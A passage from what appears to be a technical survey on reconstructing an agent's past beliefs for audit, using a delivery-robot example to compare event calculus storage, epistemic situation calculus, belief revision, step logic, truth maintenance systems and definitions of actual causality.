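The claim holds for the contents of the memory if the software stores the right times and old entries change only when the program corrects them. The program corrects an entry by filling in the end of its record interval. This loses no information, because an auditor who knows the end time knows that the entry was still open before then.

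But the query returns only stored facts, and the agent may also have believed things it inferred from them. The memory could return "the door is unlocked" without the robot's conclusion that it would reach room 2. The agent may also not have used every stored fact. In Banu's design, each stage reads only the facts that match its own query, so the stage that made a decision may not have read a fact that was in the memory at the time. The program gives each stage a fixed copy of the facts it read, with the time of reading, and an auditor would need that copy too.

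The evidence for the claim is also thin. Banu supports it with an argument from the design and worked examples. The preprint's benchmark results cover repairing malformed output and detecting compromised agents, but none measures how accurately the memory recovers past beliefs.

### Storing, caching and dropping events

Deriving everything from events would be of little use if each query had to search the whole record. Kowalski points out that a careless program does this when it examines every event to check that none ended a fluent. It then does more work than a program that carries the fluent forward with a frame axiom, which looks only at the events since the fluent began.

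Kowalski's solution is to work out which fluents an event starts and ends as soon as it arrives, and to keep a separate list for each fluent in order of time. To answer a question about time *t*, the program finds the latest event before *t* that started the fluent and the latest event up to *t* that ended it, and compares them. In a list of *k* events, each search takes time proportional to log *k*. For a door with 1,000 recorded lockings and unlockings, each search would need about ten comparisons. A question about the present needs no search, since the program can look at the end of the list. Kowalski bases his argument on step counts rather than measured running times, and he assumes that the events have a definite order and that the record of the past is complete.

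Questions about past beliefs can take longer to answer because Kowalski's lists are ordered by valid time. For example, the system may have recorded the latest locking before step 4 only at step 6. A program working out what the system believed before step 6 has to skip that entry, and it may have to skip many like it if reports often arrive late.

The cached event calculus of Luca Chittaro and Angelo Montanari does more of its computation when an event arrives. The program stores the intervals during which each fluent holds and revises them when a new event affects them, so a query only has to look up an interval. Each revision overwrites the earlier interval, which gives an auditor the same problem as any overwritten database. At step 6, the program would shorten the interval for Unlocked to end at step 3, and the cache would no longer contain the interval that covered step 4. The auditor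 could rebuild that earlier interval only from the events and their record times.

RTEC, the Run-Time Event Calculus, processes endless streams of events. At regular query times, it computes the intervals during which fluents hold, using the events inside a recent window. It carries forward the fluents that still hold at the start of the window and discards older events. The work at each query time therefore depends on how much happened in the window, however long the system has been running. A longer window allows for later reports but requires more work. With a window of three steps, the robot at step 6 would consider only events after step 3, so the person's report of the locking would arrive too late to count. With a window of four steps, the robot would take the locking into account.

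Kowalski describes an even smaller store for systems that never need to answer questions about the past. It keeps only the latest initiating event for each fluent that currently holds. LPS, which Kowalski describes as building on the event calculus, saves space in a similar way.

Dropping events can give an auditor false answers as well as missing ones, because negation as failure treats a missing event as one that never happened. Suppose the robot kept the locking at step 3 but discarded the reading at step 1. If an auditor asked whether the door was unlocked at step 2, the program would find no event that initiated Unlocked and would return "no". Discarding an event that ended a fluent causes the opposite error. If a colleague had unlocked the door at step 7 and the robot later lost that event but kept the locking, the record would imply that the door was still locked at step 8.

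A system that discards events should therefore record the cut-off and refuse to answer questions about earlier times, unless it has kept a checkpoint that covers them. The cut-off must account for both an event's valid time and when the system learned of it. If the system discards events by valid time alone, it may discard an old event that it has only just learned about. In the robot's case, that would be the locking at step 3, the only entry that explains why the trip failed.

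## What the agent believed, as distinct from what was true

A log with record times shows which facts the robot had stored when it set out at step 4, but not what it had inferred from them. The formulas used so far cannot express beliefs, because they describe only the building. Locked(S3) means the door is locked after step 3, whatever the robot believes. An auditor needs formulas about belief to derive the robot's beliefs from its axioms and log.

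### Situations the robot cannot tell apart

Robert Moore introduced such formulas into the situation calculus, and Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque fitted them to Reiter's solution to the frame problem. They represent an agent's ignorance by the situations that it cannot tell from the actual one. At the start, the robot cannot tell S0, in which the door is unlocked, from a situation that differs only in that the door is locked. The fluent K(*s′*, *s*) means that in situation *s* the agent considers *s′* possible. In the standard definition, which Kelly and Pearce restate, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible:

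Knows(φ, *s*) means ∀*s′* (K(*s′*, *s*) → φ[*s′*])

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and φ[*s′*] is the sentence φ applied to the situation *s′*. The definition requires initial situations besides S0, one for each way the world might have started as far as the agent can tell. Each is the root of its own tree of histories.

Since K is a fluent, it has a successor state axiom. The axiom uses a predicate SF(*a*, *s*), which is true if the sensor attached to action *a* gives a positive reading in *s*. For the robot, let SF(sense, *s*) be true exactly when the door is unlocked. For actions that sense nothing, SF is always true. Scherl and Levesque's axiom is:

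K(*s″*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ ∃*s′* (K(*s′*, *s*) ∧ *s″* = do(*a*, *s′*) ∧ (SF(*a*, *s′*) ↔ SF(*a*, *s*)))

After action *a*, the agent considers a situation possible if it results from doing *a* in a situation the agent previously considered possible, and if the sensor would have given the same reading in that earlier situation as it actually gave.

Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the light in room 2 is on. It then starts with four alternatives.

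| How the world might have started | After step 1 (sensing the door) | After step 2 (picking up the parcel) |
|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked, light on (the actual start) | Possible | Possible, robot holding the parcel |
| Door unlocked, light off | Possible | Possible, robot holding the parcel |
| Door locked, light on | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Door locked, light off | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The sensor shows an unlocked door at step 1. It would have shown a locked one in the last two alternatives, so the axiom removes them. Picking up the parcel gives no reading and removes no alternatives, but it puts the parcel in the robot's gripper in both of the remaining ones. The robot now knows that the door is unlocked and that it is holding the parcel, but it still does not know about the light.

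The robot remembers the reading even though no axiom states that it does. The door stays unlocked in both remaining alternatives because the successor state axiom for Locked applies to them as well as to the actual situation. In the abstract of their 1993 paper, which Paper Digest reproduces, Scherl and Levesque describe memory as a side effect of their axioms: an agent that knows something keeps knowing it unless something relevant changes. Ignorance persists in the same way, as in the example of the light.

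### Working back to what the robot knew at the start

Regression also works for questions about knowledge. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2006), in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Programs using ES*, use a rule that removes the last action from such a question. In the notation of situations, with "now" standing for whichever alternative the agent is considering, the rule is:

Knows(φ, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔
(SF(*a*, *s*) ∧ Knows(SF(*a*, now) → φ[do(*a*, now)], *s*)) ∨
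(¬SF(*a*, *s*) ∧ Knows(¬SF(*a*, now) → φ[do(*a*, now)], *s*))

The agent knows φ after the action if it knew beforehand that φ would be true given the reading it was about to get. "Did the robot know after step 2 that the door was unlocked?" regresses as follows:

1. Picking up the parcel gives no reading and does not affect the lock, so Knows(¬Locked, S2) becomes Knows(¬Locked, S1).
2. The sensor showed an unlocked door, and sensing does not affect the lock. The question becomes whether the robot knew at the start that *if* the door was unlocked, it was unlocked.

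Everyone knows that, so the answer is yes. For the light, the same procedure reduces the question to whether the robot knew at the start that if the door was unlocked, the light was on. It did not, so the answer is no.

Claßen and Lakemeyer then replace the remaining question about initial knowledge with an ordinary one about what follows from the initial knowledge base. This assumes that the initial knowledge base is *all* the agent knew, because otherwise an auditor could never establish that the agent did not know something. The rule also covers what an agent expects to learn. In their example, a robot knows that a box is in one of two rooms. Before looking in the first room, it knows that it will know where the box is afterwards, whatever it finds.

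### Levels of plausibility

Scherl and Levesque's agents can learn new facts, but they cannot correct a false belief. Suppose an agent is certain that a light is off when it is on. The light is off in every situation the agent considers possible, so when the agent looks at the light, it rules out all of them. By definition, the agent knows any sentence that is true in every situation it still considers possible. Since none remain, it knows every sentence, including that the light is both on and off.

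Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, address this by ranking the alternatives. A function pl gives each initial situation a whole number, with lower numbers for more plausible situations, and no action changes it: pl(do(*a*, *s*)) = pl(*s*). An agent believes what is true in the most plausible situations it still considers possible:

Bel(φ, *s*) means ∀*s′* ((K(*s′*, *s*) ∧ ∀*s″* (K(*s″*, *s*) → pl(*s′*) ≤ pl(*s″*))) → φ[*s′*])

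The notation uses B instead of K because the agent's beliefs may be false. Sensing still removes alternatives. If it removes all the most plausible ones, the most plausible of those left determine what the agent believes.

The main example has two rooms, each with a light. The agent is in room 2 and both lights are on, but the agent's most plausible scenario (level 0) is that it is in room 1 with the light there off. The next most plausible (level 1) is that it is in room 1 with the light there on. After that (level 2), it is in room 2 with the light there on, and the light in room 1 may be on or off.

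| What the agent does | Reading | Level that determines belief | Believed room | Believed state of the light in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 0 | 1 | Off |
| Senses the light where it is | On | 1 | 1 | On |
| Senses whether it is in room 1 | No | 2 | 2 | No belief |
| Goes to the other room | None | 2 | 1 | No belief |
| Senses the light where it is | On | 2 | 1 | On |

The agent changes its mind about the light in room 1 three times without contradicting itself. After the first reading, its belief about that light is true, but the agent holds it because it looked at the light in room 2. An auditor who checked only whether the belief was true would miss the error.

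### Noticing a mistake

In the third row, the agent also comes to believe that it was wrong about the room. Shapiro and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let Previously(φ) mean that φ was true in the situation just before the present one. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Bel(φ, *s*): the agent believes φ.
2. Bel(¬φ, do(*a*, *s*)): after action *a*, it believes the opposite.
3. ∀*s′* (φ[*s′*] ↔ φ[do(*a*, *s′*)]): the action never changes whether φ is true.

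It follows that Bel(Previously(¬φ ∧ Bel(φ)), do(*a*, *s*)). The agent believes that φ was false a moment ago and that it believed φ at the time.

The first half of this conclusion holds because φ is false in the most plausible situations that remain, and the action did not change φ, so φ was false before the action too. The second half depends on K being constrained so that every situation an agent considers possible has the same alternatives as the actual one. In each of the remaining situations, the agent therefore had the same beliefs before the action as it really had, including the belief in φ. Schwering and Lakemeyer prove a counterpart of the theorem in *A Semantic Account of Iterated Belief Revision in the Situation Calculus*, using a version of the calculus whose formulas do not mention situations.

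The third condition excludes ordinary change. An agent that believes it is in room 1, walks through the door and then believes it is in room 2 has made no mistake. An agent in this theory can tell an update from a revision by examining its own beliefs about the past, because situations are histories and each alternative includes how the present came about. An overwritten knowledge base loses this distinction.

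### Two beliefs about step 4

An auditor can now write the robot's belief at step 4 and its later belief about step 4 as separate formulas. S3 is the situation in which the robot sets out, and S6 is the situation after the person's report. The notation *s* ⊑ *s′* means that *s* is a prefix of *s′* or the same situation.

*At step 4 the agent believed that the door was unlocked:*

Bel(¬Locked(now), S3)

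*The agent now believes that the door was locked at step 4:*

Bel(∃*s* (do(go(2), *s*) ⊑ now ∧ Locked(*s*)), S6)

In each formula, the robot holds the belief in the situation written at the end, and the belief is about the situation written inside it. These two situations can differ, just as record time and valid time can. In the second formula, *s* is the situation from which the robot set out. The auditor can identify *s* because the robot tries to go to room 2 only once.

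Writing the second formula more simply, as Bel(Locked(S3), S6), would be a mistake. The definition of Bel tests a sentence by putting each alternative in place of "now". Locked(S3) does not contain "now", so it has the same truth value whichever alternative the robot is considering. The simpler formula would therefore be true because the door was locked, even if the robot had never heard of the key. Pagnucco's slides for a talk, *Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2004), list a related consequence of the definition, that an agent always believes a sentence with no situation term in it, though this holds only if the sentence is true.

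The auditor can express that the robot knows it made a mistake by adding Bel(¬Locked(now), *s*) next to Locked(*s*) inside the second formula. The formula then means that the robot believes the door was locked when it set out, and that it believed at the time that the door was unlocked.

### Testing the account on the unseen key

The first formula is false in the theory as it stands, though it ought to be true of the robot. S3 is do(lock, S2), and by the successor state axiom for K, every alternative to it has the form do(lock, *s′*). The door is locked in all of these, so the theory entails that the robot knew about the locking as soon as it happened. Kelly and Pearce trace this to the standard account's assumption that whenever an action occurs, every agent knows that it has occurred.

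An engineer might try to avoid this by applying to the alternatives only the actions the robot noticed. The door then stays unlocked in all of them at step 3, and the first formula is true, as it should be. But at step 5 the sensor shows a locked door. The reading at step 1 already removed every alternative with a locked door, so the reading at step 5 removes the rest. With no alternatives left, the robot believes every formula.

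Plausibility levels do not prevent this, because the reading at step 1 removed the locked alternatives at every level. Shapiro and colleagues state that a removed alternative never returns, and that no action can rescue an agent that has none left. Their levels help an agent recover from a wrong initial guess, but the robot's problem is a correct reading that went out of date.

*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2011) gives two possible explanations for a false belief when every change in the world comes from some action: the agent's initial belief was wrong, or a hidden action occurred. The paper concentrates on wrong initial beliefs, but an audit of the robot needs a theory that covers hidden actions.

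### Allowing for actions the robot missed

*Iterated Belief Change and Exogenous Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro and Pagnucco, 2004) extended the framework to exogenous actions. According to Pagnucco's slides, when a reading doesn't fit, the agent may suppose that an exogenous action accounts for the discrepancy. At step 5, the robot would suppose that someone had locked the door since it last looked, so it could accept both readings as correct.

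Fang and Liu (2013), in *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, also let an agent overlook an action or mistake it for another. They rank actions as well as situations. For each action, the engineer states which actions an agent might think had occurred and which of those it finds more plausible. One option is nil, an action in which nothing happens. When their theory updates the ranking of situations, the ranking of actions takes priority.

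For the door, the engineer would write that when a person turns the key out of the robot's sight, the robot finds it more plausible that nothing happened. The example then goes as follows:

1. After step 3, the robot considers two situations possible: do(nil, S2), in which the door is unlocked, and the less plausible do(lock, S2). It believes that the door is unlocked, so the first formula is true.
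2. After step 4, it believes it is in room 2, because in the more plausible history it went through an unlocked door.
3. The reading at step 5 is impossible in that history. The other history remains, and the robot now believes that someone locked the door at step 3 and that it is still in room 1.

Fang and Liu prove that an agent's beliefs never become contradictory as long as each action in the actual history was possible. This result fits the robot example well, but the model lets the robot infer slightly too much. The robot concludes that the key turned at step 3 before the person has told it anything, because that is the only step at which the engineer has allowed it to miss an action. In the original story, the key could also have turned just after the robot's attempt. To represent that doubt, the engineer would have to add another step at which the robot could miss an action. An agent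 in this theory compares only histories with the same number of steps, so the engineer has to allow for the number of hidden actions in advance.

Kelly and Pearce remove this limit. In their theory, an agent's view consists of its own observations, and the agent knows whatever is true in every situation that matches its view. Any number of hidden actions may have occurred between observations. Ordinary regression cannot handle this, because a question about knowledge now concerns histories of every length. Kelly and Pearce therefore add an operator that computes a fact's persistence condition, meaning what must be true now for the fact to remain true after any sequence of hidden actions. An agent can then answer questions about its own knowledge from its observations alone.

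Holding the parcel passes this test if the robot would notice itself letting go, but the door being unlocked fails because someone could always turn the key unseen. Even immediately after checking the door, the robot knows only that it was unlocked when it looked, not that it is unlocked now. A robot that set out only through doors it *knew* to be unlocked would therefore never leave the room. The delivery robot left because it acted on the plausible but uncertain belief that nobody had touched the lock. An auditor can use Kelly and Pearce's theory to determine what the robot was entitled to be sure of, but explaining why it left also requires a ranking in which unseen locking is unlikely.

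### Allowing for sensors that are wrong

A faulty sensor can also leave an agent with no situation it considers possible. *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* (Ma, Liu and Miller, 2012) gives an example in which an agent is in room 1 and both lights are off. The agent considers two situations possible, the correct one and one it finds more plausible, in which it is in room 2 and both lights are on. Its light sensor wrongly reports that the light is on, which rules out the correct situation. An accurate reading that it is in room 1 then rules out the other.

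Ma and colleagues repair this by never removing a situation. Instead, each reading changes the ranks. Let *m* be the highest rank among the initial situations and *t* the lowest rank among the situations that match the new reading. The new rank of a situation is:

- its old rank minus *t*, if the situation matches the reading;
- its old rank plus *m* + 1, if it doesn't.

Suppose the robot begins with "locked" and "unlocked" both at rank 0, so that *m* is 0, and that the alternatives include no hidden actions. The reading at step 1 leaves "unlocked" at 0 and moves "locked" to 1. At step 5, "locked" matches the reading and falls from 1 to 0, while "unlocked" rises to 1. The robot now believes the door is locked, and it has avoided the contradiction.

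But the robot's explanation is wrong. Nobody touches the lock in any of its alternatives, so in the one it now finds most plausible, the door has been locked from the start. The robot therefore believes that its sensor was wrong at step 1. The second formula is true, since the robot believes the door was locked at step 4. But an auditor who accepted the rest of the robot's account would look for a fault in a working sensor.

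Ma and colleagues argue that occasional errors do little harm in the long run. If some sequence of accurate readings and other actions would identify the actual situation, an agent that keeps repeating the sequence has correct beliefs at least as often as the whole sequence is accurate. If the sequence has three readings that are each right 95 per cent of the time, the agent's beliefs are correct at least about 86 per cent of the time. This average is not much help in a single audit, because under their rule the newest reading always overrides earlier ones if any situation matches it. One false reading can therefore overturn twenty accurate ones.

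Shapiro and colleagues had experimented with changing ranks and rejected them. The objection is that if the actual reading determines the new ranks in every alternative, an agent can believe that a light is off and also believe that after looking it will believe the light is on. Ma and colleagues prove that their agents have correct beliefs about their own present beliefs, but this does not answer the objection, which concerns beliefs about future beliefs. The objection seems more serious for an agent planning what to sense than for an auditor reconstructing what the agent believed.

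### Hunter and Delgrande's criticism

The order in which an agent applies updates and revisions can also matter. Hunter and Delgrande illustrate this with litmus paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. An agent believes that a white strip is litmus paper, dips it into a beaker and sees that it is still white. If the agent first updates its beliefs for the dip and then revises the result, it may conclude that it is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after a dip. It should instead revise its initial belief and conclude that the strip was ordinary paper all along.

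Hunter and Delgrande argue that formalisms which simply add a revision operator to a theory of action get such cases wrong. They exempt the theory of Shapiro and colleagues because its plausibility levels never change, so a reading taken after an action has the same effect as revising the initial beliefs and then working out the action's results. The theory does not satisfy all the AGM postulates, but Hunter and Delgrande do not count this against it, since the postulates were not meant for a mixture of actions and observations.

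Hunter and Delgrande object that this theory treats information from a sensor as always correct, so an agent can't sensibly learn that something is true and later, with no relevant action in between, that it is false. Their own method, belief evolution, resolves such conflicts by keeping the more reliable observation, which by default is the more recent one. They acknowledge that Shapiro and Pagnucco had already offered another answer by supposing that an exogenous action occurred between the two observations.

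For the robot, Shapiro and Pagnucco's answer is clearly better. Belief evolution assumes that the agent knows every action, so with its default setting the robot would discard the reading from step 1 and conclude, as under Ma and colleagues' rule, that the door had been locked from the start. But if the sensor had failed at step 1 and nobody had touched the key, it would be wrong to suppose an exogenous action. The robot gets the same two door readings in either case, so it can choose between the explanations only if its theory allows for both and ranks one above the other.

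### Where the ranking comes from

Shapiro and colleagues leave the engineer to supply these rankings, and an auditor who replays the robot's beliefs needs the same ones. Schwering and Lakemeyer point out that listing them directly is impractical, because the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of fluents, and the difference between a rank of 33 and a rank of 37 means little to anyone. Engineers find it easier to write conditionals, such as "if the door is locked, then most plausibly the guard has done his round". But many different rankings can satisfy the same conditionals, and Shapiro and colleagues also had to add statements about what the agent does *not* conditionally believe.

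Schwering and Lakemeyer avoid this by assuming that the conditionals are all the agent believes, and they prove that exactly one ranking then results. Suppose the robot holds two conditionals: "most plausibly the door is unlocked" and the one about the guard. Their procedure builds the ranking level by level:

1. Level 0 contains every situation that satisfies both conditionals. The door is unlocked in all of them.
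2. The first conditional has now done its work. No situation at level 0 has a locked door, so the second is still needed. Level 1 contains every situation in which, if the door is locked, the guard has done his round.
3. Level 2 contains every situation.

If the sensor shows a locked door, this rules out everything at level 0. The robot then moves to level 1 and believes that the guard has done his round.

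*Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) illustrates an awkward side effect of the method with penguins. An agent believes that birds most plausibly fly and have beaks, and that penguins are most plausibly birds that don't fly. It has no belief about whether a penguin has a beak, because the exception about flying cancels everything else it believed about birds. Similarly, a robot that believes "the door is unlocked" and "the light is off" as separate conditionals would stop believing that the light was off on finding the door locked. Level 0 contains only situations in which both are true, so the robot has to fall back on level 1, which contains every situation, including those with the light on. An auditor might waste time searching for an event that changed the robot's belief about the light.

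Klassen and colleagues instead rank situations by counting their abnormalities. A locked door would be one abnormality and a lit lamp another. When the robot finds the door locked, the most plausible remaining situations have only that abnormality, so it still believes that the lamp is off. Counting also allows any number of levels of plausibility, whereas *m* conditionals give at most *m* + 1. For example, an agent can find a conspiracy less plausible with each additional member.

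Klassen and colleagues also let ordinary actions change the number of abnormalities, so that an unexpected exogenous event can make a history less plausible. They describe this as more general than Shapiro and Pagnucco's treatment. If each hidden turn of the key counts as one abnormality, a robot that finds the door locked will suppose that someone locked it once, rather than locked it, unlocked it and locked it again.

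Rankings of situations don't usually cover mistakes about how the world works. As Pagnucco notes, an agent in the standard theory always believes the precondition and successor state axioms. The auditor therefore has to derive what the robot believed from the robot's axioms, which omit the self-locking latch, and what happened from the corrected ones. In *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque go further and let an agent revise its beliefs about the effects of actions, their preconditions and the results of sensing.

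### Conclusions the robot had not yet drawn

According to Pagnucco's slides, defining belief by alternatives also means that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which is called logical omniscience. If some sentences are true in all the most plausible situations, so is anything they entail, however long the proof. Real programs take time to find proofs and may act before they finish.

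Suppose the robot has never sensed the door, but its knowledge base contains three sentences: today is Friday, on Fridays the guard does his round, and when the guard does his round he locks the door. These entail that the door is locked, so every theory described above implies that the robot believed this from the start. If the robot set out for room 2 anyway, an auditor would blame its rules for selecting actions. But the robot might have had the right rules and not inferred in time that the door was locked. It would then need more time to think or a faster reasoner, not better sensors or different rules.

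If a robot derives only what its knowledge base entails, the auditor can still use entailment to rule out conclusions. For example, the robot had not concluded that the door was locked if its knowledge base did not entail this. But entailment shows only that the robot *could* have reached a conclusion, so the auditor still has to find out whether it had.

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis designed step logic for reasoning that takes time. It indexes beliefs by reasoning step, where one step is a single round of inference. At each step the agent has a finite set of beliefs, and a few rules determine the next set:

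- An internal clock adds the number of the present step.
- New observations enter the set when the agent makes them.
- If the set at step *i* contains P and P → Q, the set at step *i* + 1 contains Q.
- Other beliefs carry over from one step to the next, unless the agent has found a contradiction involving them.

The table leaves out the clock and applies these rules to the three sentences: Friday, Friday → Round, and Round → Locked. The second robot also has an earlier reading that the door is unlocked.

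| Reasoning step | Robot that has never sensed the door | Robot with an earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The three sentences | The three sentences, ¬Locked |
| 1 | The three sentences, Round | The three sentences, ¬Locked, Round |
| 2 | The three sentences, Round, Locked | The three sentences, ¬Locked, Round, Locked |
| 3 | The three sentences, Round, Locked | The three sentences, Round, Locked, and a note that step 2 contained a contradiction |

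The first robot's rules for selecting actions are to blame if it sets out after reasoning step 2, but not if it sets out after step 1, when it has not yet concluded that the door is locked.

The second robot's sentences contradict each other from the beginning, so in classical logic they entail everything, and an auditor could not use entailment to work out what this robot believed. In step logic, the contradiction has no effect until both Locked and ¬Locked appear in the set at step 2. Neither carries over to step 3. The robot derives Locked again from Round and Round → Locked, but it cannot derive ¬Locked again, so the old reading disappears.

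Step logic can also let an agent record that it lacked a particular belief at an earlier step, which is the kind of statement an auditor is looking for. But the steps are evidence about a robot only if its program reasons this way. A theorem prover that tried the rules in a different order might reach "locked" much sooner or much later. Even if the program follows the rules exactly, the auditor has to know how many reasoning steps the program completed between its last observation and its decision to go, and a log of actions and sensor readings does not contain that number.

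## Finding what caused a belief or an action

A program can close that gap by storing each conclusion when it draws it, along with the premises it used. An auditor could then look up the derivation of the robot's belief at step 4 that it could reach room 2, and find the premises that the door was unlocked and that trips through unlocked doors succeed. But an auditor who asks why the robot believed this may also want to know which event caused the belief. In this case, the robot's sensor showed an unlocked door at step 1. Often the auditor wants to know the robot's reason for setting out, which consists of the goals and beliefs its program used to choose the trip. Derivations, events and reasons need different records, and they don't always agree.

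### Beliefs stored with their justifications

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that records a justification for each belief and uses these records to keep the beliefs consistent. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes such a system as an independent module that manages the beliefs of a problem-solving program. The program draws the inferences and passes each one to the module along with its premises. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name, and it does fit better, because the module can check whether a belief has support but not whether it is true.

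The module marks a belief "in" if the agent currently holds it and "out" if it does not. A justification lists the beliefs that must be in and the beliefs that must be out for it to apply. The "out" list lets an agent assume something until it learns otherwise. The robot could store its beliefs about the trip like this:

| Belief | Must be in | Must be out | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
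| R1: the sensor showed an unlocked door at step 1 | (observation) | – | In | In |
| R5: the sensor showed a locked door at step 5 | (observation) | – | Out | In |
| L: someone has locked the door since step 1 | R1, R5 | – | Out | In |
| U: the door is unlocked | R1 | L | In | Out |
| T: trips through unlocked doors succeed | (premise) | – | In | In |
| C: the robot can reach room 2 | U, T | – | In | Out |

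At step 5, the new reading brings L in. U's justification requires L to be out, so U loses its support and goes out, and C goes out with it. The module re-examines only the beliefs that depend on the change, so it skips those about the parcel.

Support must also be well founded, meaning it cannot be circular. Suppose the robot had another rule that if it can reach room 2, the door must be unlocked. U and C would then support each other, and a program that checked only whether each belief had support would leave both in after step 5. Doyle's system withdraws both, because neither has support from outside the circle.

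If the engineer had left out L, the robot would believe at step 5 that the door was both locked and unlocked. The module would then follow the justifications back to the assumptions behind the contradiction and withdraw one of them. Doyle calls this dependency-directed backtracking and reports that it performs far better than traditional backtracking, which undoes the latest choice first. That method might start by reconsidering the parcel, which has nothing to do with the lock.

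### Beliefs labelled with their assumptions

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, published in 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. Suppose the robot assumes at step 4 that:

- A: the reading at step 1 was correct;
- B: nobody has locked the door since;
- T: trips through unlocked doors succeed.

The label for "the door is unlocked" is {A, B}, and the label for "the robot can reach room 2" is {A, B, T}. A label lists only minimal sets, meaning that none of them contains another. If the lock had also sent a message that the door was unlocked, the robot could make a further assumption, M, that the message was accurate and up to date. The first label would then gain the set {M} and the second {M, T}, and an auditor could see that the robot's belief did not depend on its sensor alone.

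At step 5, the robot adds the assumption E, that the new reading is correct. A and B together imply that the door is unlocked, while E implies that it is locked. The system therefore records {A, B, E} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. The label {A, B, T} doesn't change, because those three assumptions would still support the belief. But if the robot trusts both readings, it has to give up B, and without B it no longer believes it can reach room 2.

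The nogood also gives the auditor three possible explanations: the first reading was wrong, the second was wrong, or someone locked the door in between. The person's report at step 6 supports the third. However, labels can become very large. With 20 assumptions, a single label could contain as many as 184,756 sets, none of which contains another.

### What to archive

Both systems exist to manage an agent's present beliefs, so an auditor cannot simply consult them later. After step 5, Doyle's module still has the justification for C, but C is out and nothing shows that it was in at step 4. If someone unlocked the door and the robot sensed this at step 7, C would be in again with a different reading behind it, and an auditor who looked then would cite the wrong reading. For a later audit, the program should save:

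- each justification, with the step at which the program reported it;
- each time a belief goes in or out, with the justification that supported it;
- each assumption the robot adopted or gave up, with the step and any contradiction that prompted the change;
- the wording of the rules at the time.

These records also show which conclusions the robot had actually drawn. In the earlier example of the guard's Friday round, if the archive contains a justification for "locked" from before the robot set out, the robot's rules for selecting actions were at fault. If it contains no such justification, the robot probably ran out of time to draw the conclusion, although the program might have drawn it without reporting it to the module.

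### The event that made a condition true

A justification leads back to premises, but an auditor may want to know which event in the robot's history produced the outcome. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, define such causes for a known sequence of actions. Let σ be the situation at the end of the sequence and φ the condition to explain. Action *a*, performed in *s′*, is the primary cause of φ if:

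¬φ[*s′*] ∧ ∀*s″* (do(*a*, *s′*) ⊑ *s″* ⊑ σ → φ[*s″*])

In words, φ was false just before *a* and has been true ever since. The auditor then looks for what allowed *a* to make φ true. Regressing φ through *a* gives the condition that had to hold beforehand for *a* to have this effect, and the precondition axiom for *a* gives the condition that made the action possible. The auditor joins the two with "and", finds the action that made the combined condition true, and repeats these steps for that action until no earlier one can be found. The actions found form a causal chain.

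The choice of φ needs care. If the auditor asks why the robot was in room 1 after step 4, the definition gives no action, because the robot had been there all along. Batusov and Soutchanski ascribe a condition like this to an unknowable cause hidden by the initial situation. The auditor should ask instead about a fluent that the failure made true:

Failed(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ (∃*r* (*a* = go(*r*)) ∧ Locked(*s*)) ∨ Failed(*s*)

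A trip has failed if the robot has ever tried to change rooms while the door was locked. The search for the cause of Failed(S4) goes as follows:

1. Failed is false in S3 and true in S4, so go(2) is the primary cause.
2. Regressing Failed through go(2) gives Locked(*s*) ∨ Failed(*s*). The robot can attempt a trip in any situation, so the precondition adds nothing. The result is false in S2 and true in S3, so the locking is also a cause.
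3. Regressing that condition through the locking gives a sentence that is always true, and the precondition for locking adds ¬Locked(*s*). The door was unlocked in S0, S1 and S2, so no action made this true and the search ends.

The chain therefore consists of the locking at step 3 and the attempt at step 4. It rightly leaves out picking up the parcel. It also leaves out the sensing at step 1, because none of these axioms connects the robot's belief about the door to its decision to go.

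The method works only on a complete history. With only the robot's own log, an auditor would find no failure to explain, because according to that log the trip succeeded. The chain also can't include an omission as a cause, since every cause is an action that occurred. If a colleague should have warned the robot about the lock and didn't, the auditor has to find that out some other way.

### When a second event would have done the same

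A more familiar test, which goes back to Hume, is whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. The test fails in cases of pre-emption, where one event brings about an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose a guard bolts the door just after the person locks it. If the person had not locked it, the bolt would still have stopped the robot, so by Hume's test the locking did not cause the door to be secured. The bolting fails the test too, because the lock would have been enough.

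Under Batusov and Soutchanski's definition, the locking alone is the primary cause of the door's being "locked or bolted", because that condition became true when the key turned and bolting the door later did not change it. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) proposes a definition closer to Hume's. Liu and Belle remove an initial part of the history, then drop any later action that has become impossible, and check whether the effect still occurs. The cause is the shortest initial part whose removal prevents the effect, provided that in the real history the effect held from the end of that part onwards.

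Liu and Belle compare the definitions using two objects, C and D. C is fragile and D is not, but D becomes fragile if the robot quenches it (cools it rapidly).

| History | Effect | Causes under Batusov and Soutchanski | Cause under Liu and Belle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up C, pick up D | The robot is holding C or D | Pick up C | Both actions |
| Pick up C, drop C, pick up D | C is broken or the robot is holding D | Pick up C, drop C | All three actions |
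| Pick up C, drop C, pick up D, quench D, drop D | C or D is broken | Pick up C, drop C | Pick up C, drop C, pick up D |

In the last row, if only the first two actions were removed, the robot could still break D. Removing "pick up D" as well makes it impossible to quench or drop D, so nothing breaks. Liu and Belle concede that the result seems counterintuitive, and they list competing sequences of actions among the limitations of their definition.

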